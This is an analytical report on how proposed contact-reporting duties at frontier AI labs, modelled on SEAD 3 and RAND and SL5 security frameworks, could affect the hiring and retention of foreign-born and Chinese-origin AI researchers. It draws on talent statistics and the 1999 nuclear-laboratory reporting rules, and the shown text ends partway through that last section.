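# How contact-reporting duties could affect the recruiting and retention of foreign-born AI researchers

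## What a contact-reporting duty is and how it could affect hiring

A contact-reporting duty is an employer or government rule that requires staff to report certain contacts or relationships, usually with foreign persons or with anyone who behaves suspiciously. The US government has long imposed such duties on people who handle secrets. In 2026, security specialists proposed similar duties for frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

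These labs recruit heavily from abroad. A foreign-born researcher (one born outside the United States, whatever their citizenship now) is far more likely than a US-born colleague to have parents, old classmates or a spouse who are foreign nationals, meaning people who are not US citizens. So a rule about foreign contacts can apply equally to all staff and still mostly affect those born abroad. No published study seems to have measured whether such a rule makes foreign-born researchers at an AI lab turn down offers or leave. The evidence has to come from similar cases, and the closest is probably the Energy Department's 1999 reporting rule for its nuclear weapons laboratories.

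### Reporting an approach, reporting a relationship

Two rather different duties share the name.

In approach reporting, an employee reports something another person did. For example, an engineer might tell the security team that a stranger offered a consulting fee for a description of how the company trains its models, or that someone at a conference kept steering the conversation back to unpublished results. The engineer is a witness or a target, and the report doesn't involve anyone's family. The stranger doesn't have to look foreign, either. DiMolfetta (2026), in *China-linked hackers posed as former US officials, Anthropic employee*, reports that hackers linked to China used those identities to approach US policy researchers and then tried to steal access to their cloud accounts. Staff who had learned to report only foreigners would not have reported those messages.

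Relationship reporting depends on who the other person is, so an employee would have to report a mother in Chengdu even if she has done nothing to prompt it. The usual reason for such a rule is that a foreign state can threaten or reward an employee's relatives to put pressure on the employee, and a company that knows about those relatives can plan for it. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports a warning in Anthropic's stock-market filing that state-backed actors and competitors could put pressure on staff after they join.

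Relationship reporting is unlikely to catch a spy who took the job on instructions, because the spy will leave the handler off the form. A company may still find it easier to help an honest employee who comes under pressure if it already knows about the employee's relatives. Most of the information will come from people with little to hide, which limits the benefit to be weighed against any loss of staff.

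### The US government's model

The obvious template is *Security Executive Agent Directive 3*, which sets reporting duties for everyone who has access to classified information or holds a "sensitive position", a job whose holder could seriously damage national security even without such access. The Director of National Intelligence signed it on 14 December 2016, according to ODNI's *Security Executive Agent Directive (SEAD) 3*, a briefing from the director's office, and it took effect in June 2017. It covers contractors, consultants and grantees as well as government employees, but not the president, members of Congress or Supreme Court justices.

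Covered staff must report both approaches and relationships to the agency that sponsors their clearance, beforehand if they can and otherwise as soon as possible. Under approach reporting, everyone covered must report unofficial contact with a known or suspected foreign intelligence service, and people with Secret or Top Secret access must also report attempts to coax, bribe or blackmail them into giving up information. Relationship reporting covers any continuing association with a foreign national that involves affection, personal obligation or intimacy, and any contact in which the two exchange personal information. It applies whether they meet in person or only write to each other online. Limited or casual public contact is exempt, and after the first report, staff must file an update only when the nature of the contact changes significantly.

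A "foreign national" is anyone who is not a US citizen or US national. A friend with a green card still counts, and an aunt in Canada counts the same as an aunt in China. The employee's own birthplace makes no difference. In its published answers to agencies' questions, ODNI tells them to treat dual citizens like everyone else and to require reports only of events since the person's last background investigation. The continuing duty is therefore lighter than it looks, because the investigation has normally covered the parents and spouse already, but an AI lab that adopted the same rule would have no earlier investigation to rely on.

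For each relationship, the employee reports the other person's name, citizenship and occupation, whether the tie is business or personal, how long it has lasted, how often the two are in touch, and its current status. Employees must also submit an itinerary for private trips abroad and normally get prior approval, which the agency can refuse. People with Top Secret access also report foreign bank accounts, foreign property, votes in foreign elections, marriages, and any foreign roommate who stays longer than 30 days. All covered staff must report certain things about each other, such as unexplained wealth or alcohol abuse.

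Someone who fails to report can lose eligibility for classified work, which in many of these positions means losing the job. Agencies analyse the reports and pass any that raise concerns to counterintelligence or law enforcement officials.

Private companies already work under this system. The *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), the federal rulebook for contractors, extended the directive to their cleared employees. Government agencies analyse the reports, and inspectors from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) check compliance during their security reviews. Clearances go almost entirely to US citizens, so the government applies its rule to people it has already filtered by citizenship. A frontier lab would be applying it to foreign nationals, for whom "foreign contact" may describe nearly everyone they grew up with. Because of this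 difference, any evidence from cleared workplaces may not fully apply to frontier labs.

### What the proposals for AI labs contain

The most explicit version comes from the research organisation RAND. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines how a company could protect its algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. Insights are harder to guard than a model's weights (the numerical parameters that result from training) because weights can be kept on a few secure servers, while insights spread through documents, chats and people's memories. The experts RAND consulted rated human spying as highly feasible for attackers at every skill level.

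The framework has five security levels, each designed for a stronger class of attacker. Level three is meant to stop criminal syndicates and disgruntled insiders, and it adds background screening of new hires and software that flags unusual behaviour. Level four is meant to withstand the standard operations of leading state intelligence services, and it adds "relationship-reporting requirements". Level five requires staff to hold a government clearance or equivalent to access certain insights, and it includes on-site living quarters.

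Under RAND's reporting measure, staff with access to the most sensitive insights must disclose to the company's insider-risk team "all relationships that could present conflicts or coercion risks". The definition doesn't mention foreign contacts, so a researcher engaged to somebody at a rival lab would have to report the relationship, while one whose cousin in Lyon poses no risk arguably would not. This is narrower than Directive 3 but also vaguer, since employees have to judge for themselves which of their relationships are dangerous. Somebody with a brother at a Chinese state university may be uncomfortable stating in writing that the relationship could be a risk.

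Brass-Gershovich and colleagues present all this as a description of what a given level of protection would require and do not recommend that any lab adopt it. The experts they consulted argued most about measures that would significantly harm productivity, collaboration and culture. Those who wanted strong security and those who stressed the drawbacks mostly agreed that security was needed and that the drawbacks were large. They disagreed about whether the added security was worth the drawbacks at a particular company.

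The second proposal, from the non-profit SL5 Task Force, covers personnel rules in more detail. The group wants labs to be able to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states by 2028 or 2029. Its draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sorts every position into one of five sensitivity levels according to its access to protected models and critical infrastructure. The lowest level is for ordinary corporate access and the highest is for custodians of model weights. Foreign contact reporting and limits on second jobs begin at the middle level, travel notification begins one level higher, and restrictions that continue after employment apply only at the top. Staff at every level complete a "Private SF-86", a disclosure packet modelled on the form used to apply for a government clearance. They could therefore disclose much of what they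 would have to report under a contact-reporting duty before that duty applies to them.

A RAND level describes a whole organisation's defences, while an SL5 sensitivity level describes one person's access. A lab could therefore defend itself to the highest standard and still exempt most of its staff from contact reporting. The number of researchers in the middle level or above would depend on where the lab sets the boundaries between levels, and the draft leaves the detailed definitions to a separate document. It also lists how to screen non-US citizens to an equivalent standard as an open question, which is a major gap for frontier labs because they employ many non-US citizens.

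A third approach would have employers screen people for foreign contacts instead of excluding them by nationality. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) points to a provision in the US arms-export rules that lets a company screen foreign employees for "substantive contacts" with certain countries: regular travel there, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, or business or financial ties. This is nearly the reverse of Directive 3's logic, because a disclosure about family lets a foreign researcher keep access they might otherwise lose. People may respond differently to the same question when the answer can help them.

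### What labs are known to do already

No public source shows that any frontier lab now requires its staff to report foreign contacts or relationships. Labs publish little about internal security, so a lab may well have such a rule without having announced it.

The security measures that AI companies have disclosed do not include a contact-reporting duty. Anthropic told the Financial Times that it runs strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring, as Constantin reported, and it has recruited from the intelligence services for roles that monitor its own staff. It hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026 up to mid-November, compared with 14 in all of 2025 and nine in 2024 (Ma, 2026, *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*). OpenAI has hired from the CIA and put a former FBI official in charge of corporate security. Meta keeps its superintelligence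 team in a building that other employees cannot enter. People who come from the intelligence services have worked under Directive 3, so someone has probably suggested a similar rule.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) is meant to protect employees who choose to report concerns about workplace conduct, business practices or the safety of the company's technology. It allows anonymous reports and forbids retaliation against people who make them in good faith. A relationship-reporting duty would instead require employees to disclose facts about themselves, under their own names.

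The labs' current security level supports the same conclusion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) says that reviews placed both companies at or just below level three of a five-level scale. If that is RAND's scale for model weights, the companion to its scale for insights, relationship reporting belongs to the next level up. The labs are under pressure to reach that level. CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, on suspicion of planting a recording device in a company conference room. One arrest is little evidence of whether a reporting form would have helped, but companies tend to write new rules after such events.

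### How a reporting form could change a career decision

There are four plausible routes from such a rule to a researcher's choice of employer, and they need not all operate at once.

Most obviously, a contact-reporting duty could insult researchers, who may read it as a statement that the company regards people like them as likely spies. Their reaction depends on the rule's wording and their own past experience. A rule that covers every foreign national may look like routine bureaucracy to somebody from Canada but like an accusation to somebody from China who has watched colleagues come under investigation. The rule can also have a chilling effect, in which people give up lawful activity because they fear it will bring suspicion or punishment. They stop calling an old classmate or skip a conference in Shanghai, and the company may never hear about it.

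Reporting is also more work for some researchers than for others. In this example, which uses invented numbers, a lab copies the relationship clause of Directive 3 and has no earlier background files. One researcher was born in China, took a first degree there and is married to a Chinese citizen. A US-born colleague does the same job and is about as sociable.

| Reportable relationships (illustrative) | Researcher born in China | US-born colleague |
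|---|---|---|
| Spouse, parents and sibling | 4 | 0 |
| Other relatives in regular touch | 6 | 0 |
| Former classmates living abroad | 8 | 1 |
| Former classmates in the US who are not citizens | 5 | 3 |
| Close friends at work who are not US citizens | 4 | 4 |
| **Total in the first year** | **27** | **8** |
| New or changed relationships in a later year | 6 | 2 |
| First-year total if the rule covered only Chinese citizens | 25 | 2 |

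The US-born colleague has more to report than one might expect, because so many people at the lab are foreign nationals. At 20 minutes a report, the first year's reports take the foreign-born researcher nine hours and the US-born colleague under three, and later years take much less. Six extra hours of paperwork seems unlikely to make anyone give up a frontier-lab job. The content of the reports may matter more than the time, because the foreign-born researcher has to hand over their parents' names and occupations, while the US-born colleague mostly lists friends from work.

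Narrowing the rule to a single country reduces the total number of reports but makes the imbalance worse, even though it sounds considerate. The ratio in the table rises from a little over three to one to more than twelve to one. RAND's wording would shorten the lists further, to perhaps five relationships for one researcher and none for the other. Under an approach-reporting rule, each might have one strange message to report in an ordinary year, although a foreign intelligence service could well choose to approach the researcher with family within its reach.

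The third route is the fear of a mistake. Directive 3 leaves a good deal to judgement, such as when an old classmate in a group chat becomes a continuing association, or whether a cousin's new job at a state research institute changes the nature of the contact. More relationships mean more chances to get this wrong. Suppose that people overlook any given reportable relationship 2 percent of the time, independently of the others. The chance of at least one omission is then 1 − 0.98ⁿ, where n is the number of relationships. That is about 15 percent with eight relationships and about 42 percent with 27. Whether this worries researchers depends on how the company responds to an omission. Treating it as an oversight and asking for a correction is a nuisance, but suspending access puts the researcher's job at risk, and for someone on a work visa perhaps the right to stay in the country as well.

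Last, reports could reach the government, as they are designed to under Directive 3. A private lab has no such automatic channel, but a researcher could reasonably doubt that the files would stay inside the company. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that labs may need information-sharing arrangements with the government to vet people adequately. In April 2026, senators wrote to nine technology companies to ask about their personnel vetting and how many nationals of the People's Republic of China each employs, according to Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026). A headcount reveals far less than a list of employees' relatives, but a company that holds such a list can be legally ordered to produce it. Even employees who trust their employer completely might therefore not want the list to exist.

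The second of these routes is about effort and looks like the weakest. The others depend on researchers' trust in what the rule means, how the company treats mistakes, and who else will read their answers. The effect is therefore hard to predict from a rule's text alone, and the same form could go almost unnoticed in one lab but cause an uproar in another.

### Joining, leaving and staying out of the way

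A contact-reporting duty could affect researchers' decisions to join a lab and their decisions to leave one in different ways. Candidates with several offers can easily avoid the rule by signing elsewhere. They know little about how the company applies it, so they must judge it by its wording and the company's reputation. No one records the people who never apply, so a lab could lose them for years without noticing.

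Current employees have more to lose by leaving, including unvested shares, colleagues, a half-finished project, and often an immigration process tied to the employer. They also know the security team, which may or may not reassure them. But a rule introduced after they joined changes terms they had already accepted, and people can resent a rule imposed this way even if they would not have minded it in an offer letter. If they do leave, the employer has a record of the departure.

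If a tiered scheme requires reporting only from the middle level of access up, a researcher can stay with the company and avoid reporting by declining the more sensitive work. The lab would then lose that person's help on the projects it cares about most, but its retention figures would not change.

The effect also depends on how many labs adopt the rule. If only one does, a researcher who objects can move to a nearby competitor and stay in the United States. If all the leading US labs adopt it, perhaps under government pressure, the researcher's remaining options are universities, smaller companies and other countries.

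### Three predictions

People who argue about contact-reporting rules tend to expect one of three outcomes. Cases such as the weapons laboratories and the China Initiative offer a partial test of each.

Foreign-born staff may take the duty as a sign that their employer suspects them. Surveys could test this by comparing foreign-born and US-born employees of the same lab, before and after the rule takes effect, on their trust in the employer and their plans to leave. If trust fell or plans to leave rose only among foreign-born employees, that would be good evidence. So would signs of a chilling effect, such as fewer visits home or fewer papers with co-authors abroad. A survey taken only after the rule took effect would be much weaker evidence, because people who already distrusted the company would probably dislike the rule too.

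Another claim is that researchers will leave for competitors abroad. Just Security has published a version of this warning about any vetting regime that treats every foreign national as a presumptive risk. Testing the claim would require data on departures by country of origin and destination, and a comparison with similar labs that had no such rule. Destination matters because a researcher's move from one Californian lab to another is evidence that the rule was unpleasant, but not that it helped a foreign rival. For recruiting, the equivalent evidence would be data on declined offers and where those candidates went.

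The remaining view is that the duty will matter little compared with pay and visas. If it is right, acceptance and departure rates should stay flat when the rule takes effect but change when salaries or immigration rules do. An experiment could test this more directly by showing researchers pairs of hypothetical job offers and estimating how much extra salary would offset a reporting requirement.

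However, finding no change in departures at one lab would be weak evidence that contact reporting has no effect. Suppose a lab has 300 foreign-born researchers, of whom 10 percent leave in a normal year. If a rule raised that to 13 percent, 39 would leave instead of 30. Chance alone typically changes the number of departures by about eight from one year to the next, so an effect of that size could easily be mistaken for noise. A lab would also probably introduce contact reporting alongside other security measures. RAND's framework places it at the same level as travel approval, surveillance of staff communications and searches at the door, any of which might have led someone to leave that year.

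Some of the predictions can be true together. Large numbers of departures abroad would contradict the view that the duty hardly matters. But people can feel deeply insulted by a rule and stay anyway, because the pay is very high or because they are two years away from a green card. A survey could therefore find widespread anger even while headcount stays stable, so neither measure is a reliable guide to the other.

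## How far US AI labs depend on foreign-born and Chinese-origin researchers

The harm a contact-reporting duty could do to a lab's recruiting and retention depends partly on how many of its researchers come from abroad. No frontier lab publishes that number. The available studies instead cover conference authors, highly cited scientists or new graduates at US institutions, and report foreign shares of about 60 to 70 percent. China is the largest single source in nearly all of these studies.

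The totals are similar partly by coincidence, since the studies count different groups. One counts people who earned their first degree abroad, another counts people who are not US citizens, and a third counts anyone with a foreign birthplace or any foreign schooling. A contact-reporting duty would affect a slightly different group from any of these.

### Authors at the leading AI conference

The longest-running measure counts researchers with papers at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the field's most selective conferences. MacroPolo, a think tank that closed in 2025, began the series with its Global AI Talent Tracker. It sampled 675 researchers with papers accepted in 2019, when NeurIPS accepted roughly one paper in five, and looked up where each had studied and worked. It treated the country of a person's first degree as their country of origin,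 so a "Chinese-origin" researcher in these studies is someone with a first degree from a Chinese university.

*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) returns to that sample and reports that 59 percent of the researchers worked at US institutions in 2019. Of those, 31 percent had taken a first degree in the United States, 27 percent in China, 11 percent in India and 11 percent in Europe.

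MacroPolo's *America's Got AI Talent* (2020) estimated that if everyone of Chinese origin who studied or worked in the United States went back to China, the United States would lose 29 percent of its top AI researchers and China would more than double its own number. Nobody expects a contact-reporting duty to cause departures on that scale, but the estimate gives an upper limit on the loss.

MacroPolo repeated the count for the 2022 conference. After the December 2025 conference, The Economist applied the same method to a random sample of 600 papers with almost 4,000 authors. It found that roughly 35 percent of authors at US institutions had a first degree from a Chinese university, and about as many had one from an American university.

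| First degree of authors at US institutions | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 31% | 37% | about 35% |
| China | 27% | 38% | about 35% |
| Everywhere else | 42% | 25% | about 30% |

The foreign-educated share has stayed between 63 and 69 percent, but a larger part of it now comes from China. The small drop in the Chinese share after 2022 may be sampling error, since samples of this size can easily be off by a few points.

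A much larger count suggests the opposite. *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, the Carnegie Endowment's September 2026 successor to MacroPolo's project, covers more than 10,000 authors from the 2025 conference, about 40 percent of the total. It finds that the share of US-based researchers with Chinese first degrees rose by four percentage points between 2022 and 2025. Added to the earlier 38 percent, that would make about 42 percent.

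Carnegie's other figures allow a rough check. Of every 1,000 authors, about 340 work in the United States. About 130 took their first degree in the United States, and 89 percent of those, or 116, still work there. These 116 make up about 34 percent of the US-based group, very close to The Economist's result. About 570 of the 1,000 took their first degree in China, and 31 percent of those, or 177, work outside China, so they could make up at most 52 percent of the US-based group. Some of them surely work in places like Singapore or Britain, so a share of 35 to 42 percent is plausible.

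Small changes between editions deserve some caution, because MacroPolo originally reported that 42 percent of top researchers worked in the United States in 2022, while Carnegie now gives 46 percent for the same year.

### Where the 38 percent figure belongs

The 38 percent in the table is probably the most quoted number in this debate, and writers often apply it to the wrong group. Just Security, for example, applies it to everyone who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading conferences, wherever they worked.

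MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) states that people of US and Chinese origin together made up 75 percent of the top AI researchers at US institutions in 2022, up from 58 percent in 2019. WRAL TechWire's *In One Key Artificial Intelligence Metric, China Pulls Ahead of the U.S.*, a reprint of a New York Times report on the same study, splits the 2022 total into 38 percent Chinese and 37 percent American, and the 2019 total into 27 percent Chinese and 31 percent American. Worldwide, the Chinese-origin share of top researchers was higher, at 47 percent in 2022.

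The mistake may come from a web page titled *The Global AI Talent Tracker* and labelled version 3.0, which gives the worldwide share for 2024 as 38 percent. Its numbers are hard to believe. They imply that the Chinese share of the world's top researchers fell sharply after 2022, whereas Carnegie reports that it rose to 57 percent by 2025. The page also gives the share of China-educated researchers who still work in China as 11 percent, compared with 69 percent from Carnegie and 68 percent from The Economist.

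Just Security also repeats the page's claim that 72 percent of China-educated AI researchers now work at US institutions. The Economist's data imply a share closer to 22 percent. About 32 percent of all authors work for American organisations, and 35 percent of those have Chinese first degrees, so this group makes up about 11 percent of all authors. That is about 22 percent of the authors who began their studies in China, who make up 51 percent of the total. The difference matters for policy because most Chinese researchers work in China, whereas the 72 percent figure suggests that they have few good alternatives to the United States.

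### The most accomplished researchers and the newest graduates

The often-quoted estimate that 70 percent of leading US-based AI researchers are foreign comes from *Voices of Innovation*, a paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. It draws on three lists of 100 researchers with US affiliations: those with the most AI papers from 2010 to 2021, those with the most citations, and those with the highest h-index, a score based on both papers and citations. The lists overlapped and contained 217 people, of whom at least 152, or 70 percent, were foreign-born or foreign-educated.

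CSET looked for evidence that a person was born, went to high school, or studied for any degree abroad. A researcher from Ohio with a doctorate from Cambridge could therefore count as foreign. CSET also left out anyone whose background was unclear, so the estimate could be too high or too low. Just Security dates the estimate to July 2023, but CSET recorded people's jobs as of September 2022, and most of the researchers were late in their careers or retired. CSET thinks most of those from abroad probably reached the United States before 2010. About 74 percent of the 217 had worked mainly at universities during the period. These researchers built the field, and many of the engineers now training frontier models would have been at school when those from abroad arrived.

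The best source on people about to enter the job market is the White House Council of Economic Advisers' *AI Talent Report* (January 2025), which counts US degrees in fields that give useful training for AI work. Non-citizens earned 59 percent of the relevant doctorates in 2022 and have earned more than half every year since 2003. (The figure in the report's summary, "nearly half", doesn't match the report's own data.) Non-citizens also earned between 40 and 60 percent of the relevant master's degrees in recent years, but only 11 percent of the bachelor's degrees.

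The economists defined "relevant" broadly, counting 154 fields, including chemical engineering and semiconductor manufacturing because AI also depends on hardware. Only 205 of the doctorates awarded in 2022 were in a field called artificial intelligence, and 1,484 were in computer science. A lab that recruits from a few elite computer science departments might find quite a different mix of nationalities. The report also records citizenship at graduation, and some foreign graduates will go home while others will eventually become Americans. Still, a lab hiring new doctoral graduates is probably choosing from a pool that is more than half foreign nationals.

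### What is known about individual labs

None of these groups is the same as the staff of a frontier lab. University scientists need publications to get promoted, while the labs keep much of their best work private. The Economist notes of its own figures that Chinese academics may have stronger reasons to publish at NeurIPS, and that leading American researchers increasingly work at labs that publish little.

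The conference data also include graduate students, and more than 60 percent of the top AI students in the United States in 2019 were international. Excluding students would lower the foreign share of the US pool but barely change the Chinese-origin share. MacroPolo estimated that removing all international students would shrink the pool by nearly 20 percent, which implies that students made up a little under a third of it. Chinese-origin researchers were 32 percent of the students and 29 percent of the whole pool, so without students their share would have been about 28 percent.

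MacroPolo also counted researchers by where their employer has its headquarters, so a Google researcher in Zurich counts as working "at US institutions". That may suit the question here, since a company's reporting rule could well cover its foreign offices, but the figure is a poor measure of how many researchers live in the United States.

The few company-level numbers vary widely. When Meta announced its superintelligence lab in June 2025, it named 11 researchers who were joining. All 11 were immigrants educated in other countries, and seven were born in China, according to Metz and Tan's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025). These were star hires for a single team, so their backgrounds are weak evidence about Meta's wider workforce. A leaked list of the lab's researchers, which The Economist also cites, described half as being from China.

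The share looks much lower at OpenAI. The Economist looked up 483 people credited on GPT-5, released in 2025, and found that 15 percent, or about 72, had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. The credits include marketing, design and leadership staff as well as researchers, which probably lowers the figure. But this could explain the whole gap with the conference figure of 35 percent only under rather extreme assumptions. All of the roughly 72 people with Chinese degrees would have to be researchers, and the 483 could include no more than about 207 researchers in total. The conference figure therefore probably overstates the share of OpenAI's research staff with Chinese degrees. Neither figure counts people born in China who studied only in the United States.

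Visa data give only a rough measure of how far AI labs depend on foreign-born researchers. Metz and Tan report that Meta received about 6,300 approvals in 2025 for H-1B visas, the main temporary visa for skilled workers. Only Amazon received more. Meta's figure covers the entire company, including many people who don't work on frontier AI, and excludes foreign nationals who already have green cards.

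The only public comparison between two labs seems to be a passing remark on a podcast. *前OpenAI研究员称Anthropic“不喜欢招中国人”* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, said OpenAI had more Chinese staff than Anthropic and claimed that Anthropic doesn't like to hire Chinese people. DePue gave no figures, and a remark by one former employee of a competitor is weak evidence about Anthropic's hiring. The claim could still affect recruiting if potential applicants believe it, because a contact-reporting duty would look worse at a lab with that reputation than elsewhere.

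The estimated size of the problem depends heavily on what share of a lab's researchers are of Chinese origin. If a duty caused one in ten Chinese-origin researchers to leave, a lab where they make up 15 percent of the research staff would lose 1.5 percent of its researchers, and a lab where they make up half would lose 5 percent. The companies could determine this share from their own personnel records, and the counts of Chinese nationals that senators requested in April 2026 would provide part of the answer.

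### One workforce, several shares

Even a lab with perfect records could give several accurate answers when asked how many of its researchers are foreign. The following example uses invented numbers for a team of 100.

| Group (illustrative) | People | Foreign-born | Foreign first degree | Foreign national |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born and educated in the US | 35 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Born in China, first degree there, still a Chinese citizen | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
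| Born in China, first degree there, now a US citizen | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Born in China, first degree in the US, still a Chinese citizen | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Born in China, first degree in the US, now a US citizen | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Born elsewhere abroad, first degree there, still a foreign national | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Born elsewhere abroad, first degree there, now a US citizen | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
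| Born elsewhere abroad, first degree in the US, now a US citizen | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| **Whole team** | **100** | **65** | **53** | **41** |
| **China only** | | **35** | **28** | **23** |

Of the team's members, 65 percent were born abroad, 53 percent earned their first degree abroad and 41 percent are currently foreign nationals. The Chinese share is 35 percent by birth, 28 percent by first degree and 23 percent by current nationality. Accurate accounts of the same team can therefore give very different figures, depending on which measure they use.

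The tracker's method counts people born in China as American if they took their first degree in the United States. Brookings' *US security and immigration policies threaten its AI leadership* gives the example of a core member of the team behind Sora, OpenAI's video generator, who went to high school in Nanjing before taking a first degree at Berkeley. The method would also count an American who went to college in Toronto as foreign, though such cases are probably rarer.

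Nationality is the right measure for some rules. For example, US export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, but a US citizen's birthplace doesn't matter. Nationality also matters for anyone whose visa depends on their job.

But nationality is a poor predictor of who would have relationships to report. When a researcher from Shanghai becomes a US citizen, their parents are still Chinese citizens in Shanghai. The example includes 24 foreign-born US citizens. A headcount by nationality would leave out all of them, but a relationship rule modelled on the government's directive would apply in full to most of them.

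Country of birth is probably the best single stand-in for having foreign family to report, though an imperfect one. Someone who moved to Texas at age three with the whole family may have nobody abroad to report, while some US-born staff are married to foreign nationals or have parents who never became citizens. If 10 of the 35 US-born researchers in the example and 60 of the 65 foreign-born ones had a close relative who was a foreign national, the rule would require 70 people to report family, compared with the 41 who are foreign nationals themselves.

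Researchers also form foreign ties through work. CSET found that 82 of the 217 leading researchers it studied had written at least one paper with a colleague in China between 2010 and 2021, and that the group collaborated with China more than with any other country. Researchers from abroad had an average international collaboration rate of about 50 percent, compared with 38 percent for those born and educated in the United States. About 40 percent of those from abroad worked most often with people in their likely country of origin. A co-author isn't necessarily a reportable contact, but years of joint work often lead to friendship. Staff at frontier labs publish less, so they may form fewer new ties this way, but many of them came from universities and kept their earlier ties.

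A survey of how many close relatives, friends and regular collaborators lab staff have who are foreign nationals would therefore be more useful here than any of the published shares, but no lab seems to have published such a survey.

### India, Europe and the rest of the world

A rule that covers every foreign national would affect researchers from many friendly countries as well as those from China, which gets most of the attention in this debate. In CSET's group, 50 of the 152 people from abroad came from China, 14 from India, 10 from the United Kingdom and nine from Taiwan. Two-thirds of the people from abroad came from outside China, compared with about 40 percent in the 2022 conference data.

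Age probably explains part of the gap, since the researchers CSET studied arrived decades ago, when Chinese universities produced fewer AI scientists. The ranking of origin countries also changes with the kind of work. The Institute for Progress' *High-Skilled Immigration* cites another CSET study of 50 promising US AI start-ups from 2019, of which 66 percent had an immigrant founder. India and Israel were the leading countries of origin among those founders.

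India's role in top research may be shrinking. In 2019, nearly all the Indian-educated researchers in MacroPolo's sample had gone abroad to work or study. By 2022, a fifth were staying in India to work. Carnegie found that India's share of top researchers had fallen another two percentage points by 2025, and that a smaller share of Indian researchers were working in the United States.

Europe still loses many of its researchers. Only 60 percent of top researchers with a European first degree worked in Europe in 2025, compared with 77 percent for South Korea and 89 percent for the United States. Carnegie judges that Europe has become slightly more attractive as a place to work since 2022, but has declined on most other measures.

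Whether a rule covered contacts with all foreign nationals or only those from a few listed countries would matter to a large part of a US lab's staff. A country list would spare perhaps half of the foreign-educated researchers, except those with friends or relatives from a listed country. The reporting would then fall mainly on Chinese-origin researchers, who are the largest single group and perhaps the hardest to replace, since well-funded employers at home could also hire them.

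### Are fewer researchers coming from China?

The share of Chinese-educated researchers who go to the United States has fallen steeply. In 2019, 56 percent of the Chinese-origin researchers in MacroPolo's sample were in the United States and 34 percent were in China. The Economist put the share in China at 58 percent in 2022 and 68 percent in 2025. Carnegie's much larger sample gives almost the same figures, 57 and 69 percent. If the earlier calculation from The Economist's data is right, the share in the United States had fallen to about 22 percent by 2025.

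The US share of Chinese-origin researchers has fallen, but the number working at US institutions may still have grown because the conference grew so much. These researchers made up about 16 percent of all authors in 2019 and about 11 percent in 2025, while the number of accepted papers rose from 1,428 to 5,823. Unless the number of authors per paper fell sharply, there were well over twice as many of these researchers in 2025 as in 2019.

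Neither figure measures new arrivals directly. An author who appears at a US institution in 2025 may have arrived in 2024 or in 2004, so a country could stop admitting foreign researchers and still have many of them for years. Sheehan and Zhuang rightly describe the evidence of declining arrivals as limited. Annual counts of Chinese students who start AI doctorates at US universities, or of Chinese graduates who take first jobs at US labs, would be much better evidence.

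Still, most signs point to a real decline in America's ability to attract early-career researchers. Carnegie suggests this is because Chinese graduates can now find good AI jobs at home and because the United States has made visas harder to get, particularly for graduate students in science and engineering. The Economist reports that none of the core contributors to DeepSeek R1, the Chinese model that surprised American competitors in January 2025, held a degree from outside China. It also reports that Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students in 2025, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document its researchers' ties to Chinese institutions. Those students would have been candidates for US labs around 2030.

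Researchers already established in the United States seem much less likely to move. Of 100 Chinese-origin researchers at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at US institutions six years later. This may be changing somewhat, since The Economist found that 28 percent of Chinese researchers with foreign graduate degrees had gone back to China by 2025, up from 12 percent in 2019.

This makes the behavior of current staff a risky guide to how recruits would react to a contact-reporting duty. Most of the people who stayed had chosen the United States when China offered far fewer jobs at the frontier of AI, and many had since gained a home, a family or a professorship there. A 24-year-old finishing a degree at Tsinghua, one of China's top universities, can compare an American offer with a good one in Beijing, and could be put off by a rule that barely bothers those who stayed.

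The decline began before any frontier lab was known to have a contact-reporting rule, so a further fall in applications from China after a lab introduced one would not by itself show that the rule caused it.

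## The nuclear weapons laboratories after the 1999 reporting rules

In the summer of 1999, the US Energy Department told about 67,000 workers to report friendships, romances and professional relationships with people from certain countries. The department owns the three laboratories that design and maintain US nuclear weapons: Los Alamos, Sandia and Lawrence Livermore. The laboratories employed many scientists born in Asia and competed with universities and software companies for staff, so their experience is the closest precedent for a contact-reporting duty at a frontier AI lab.

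The laboratories also had trouble recruiting Asian and Asian-American scientists at about this time. But the rule came during a spy scandal, along with several harsher measures, and some of the clearest signs of trouble appeared before the rule.

### What staff had to report

The rule dates from 14 July 1999, when the energy secretary, Bill Richardson, signed *Unclassified Foreign Visits and Assignments* (1999), a pair of directives on foreign visitors. It required that counterintelligence officers be told of any "close and continuing contact" between staff and visitors or assignees from a sensitive country. Sensitive countries are those on an Energy Department list, and their nationals and visits involving them draw extra security checks. An assignee was a foreign national who spent more than 30 days at a facility. This included foreign employees, so a reportable contact could be a colleague.

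The rules treated a contact as close and continuing if it involved affection or personal obligation. A contact also qualified if the two people spent private time together and discussed sensitive professional and personal information, or if one of them sought such information. The rules covered emails but not incidental contact. Green-card holders counted as foreign nationals. A person could also count as being from a sensitive country by working for one of its institutions, as a German professor at a Chinese university did.

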